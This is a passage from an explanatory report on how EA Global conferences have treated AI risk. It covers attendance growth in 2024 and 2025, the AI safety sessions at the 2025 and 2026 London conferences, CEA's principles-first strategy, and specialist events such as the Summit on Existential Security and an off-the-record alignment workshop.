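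The rival explanation works less well for people without Karnofsky's connections. He could telephone a professor or ask to meet MIRI, whereas a student in Melbourne could read *Superintelligence* but would not meet a future colleague by doing so. CEA later saw a similar pattern at small retreats, where those who gained most were often people who had been less connected to the core of the community, according to *Summit on Existential Security 2023* (2023). If the early conferences advanced work on AI risk, they probably did so by recruiting such people, whose decisions are much less well documented than a foundation's. The organisers' estimate of at most 110 newcomers in 2015 suggests a modest effect.

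### The conferences of 2025 and 2026

EA Global has grown a great deal since then. The number of people who attended at least one EA Global conference rose from 2,294 in 2024 to 2,943 in 2025 (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, *CEA is growing again*, 2026). The largest conference so far, in London in June 2025, had 1,596 attendees. The organisers think that more than 10,000 meetings probably took place there over the weekend. If most were between two people, each attendee had about a dozen.

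Nobody seems to have counted the sessions at these conferences by cause, so AI's share can't be compared with the 5% to 7% it had between 2013 and 2016. AI clearly has a secure place, though. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse closed the London conference with a session on how effective altruism relates to AI safety, and more than 400 people came, some of them standing, according to *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025). That was about a quarter of the attendees. The programme also included Rachel Glennerster, a panel on insect farming, and early results from a project on whether digital systems could be conscious.

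When CEA last searched for a chief executive, its board was open to other strategic directions, and CEA could have focused more on AI. Zach, who got the job, instead committed it to a "principles-first" approach, which means promoting the method of effective altruism and letting people choose among causes. CEA now also employs someone to lead a separate programme of AI events.

The 2026 conference in London ran from 29 to 31 May (*robertharling's quick takes*). MIT FutureTech (2026), a research group that studies the economics of AI, sent eight people, who met people from the World Bank, Rethink Priorities, Epoch (which tracks progress in AI) and the British government's AI safety institute. The group found a lot of interest in its work among people in AI safety and governance. A team with that specialty would naturally seek them out, so we can't infer much about the conference as a whole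 from its account. But its attendance does show that a group working on AI still finds a general EA conference worth travelling to.

Much of the discussion among specialists has moved elsewhere. In 2023 CEA planned a Summit on Existential Security for about 160 people, a tenth the size of EA Global. The event was invitation-only, and a committee of eight advisers chose some of the guests. Guests stayed on site and spent their time in group sessions on how to reduce existential risk. CEA convened another summit in 2026. The format resembles that of the 2013 Summit, though campaigners against poverty and factory farming also attended in 2013.

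Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, also hold their own workshops. People from Google DeepMind, Oxford and several safety organisations spoke at one in London. Everything said at the venue was off the record by default, according to *London Alignment Workshop*, so a reporter would need a person's permission to quote them.
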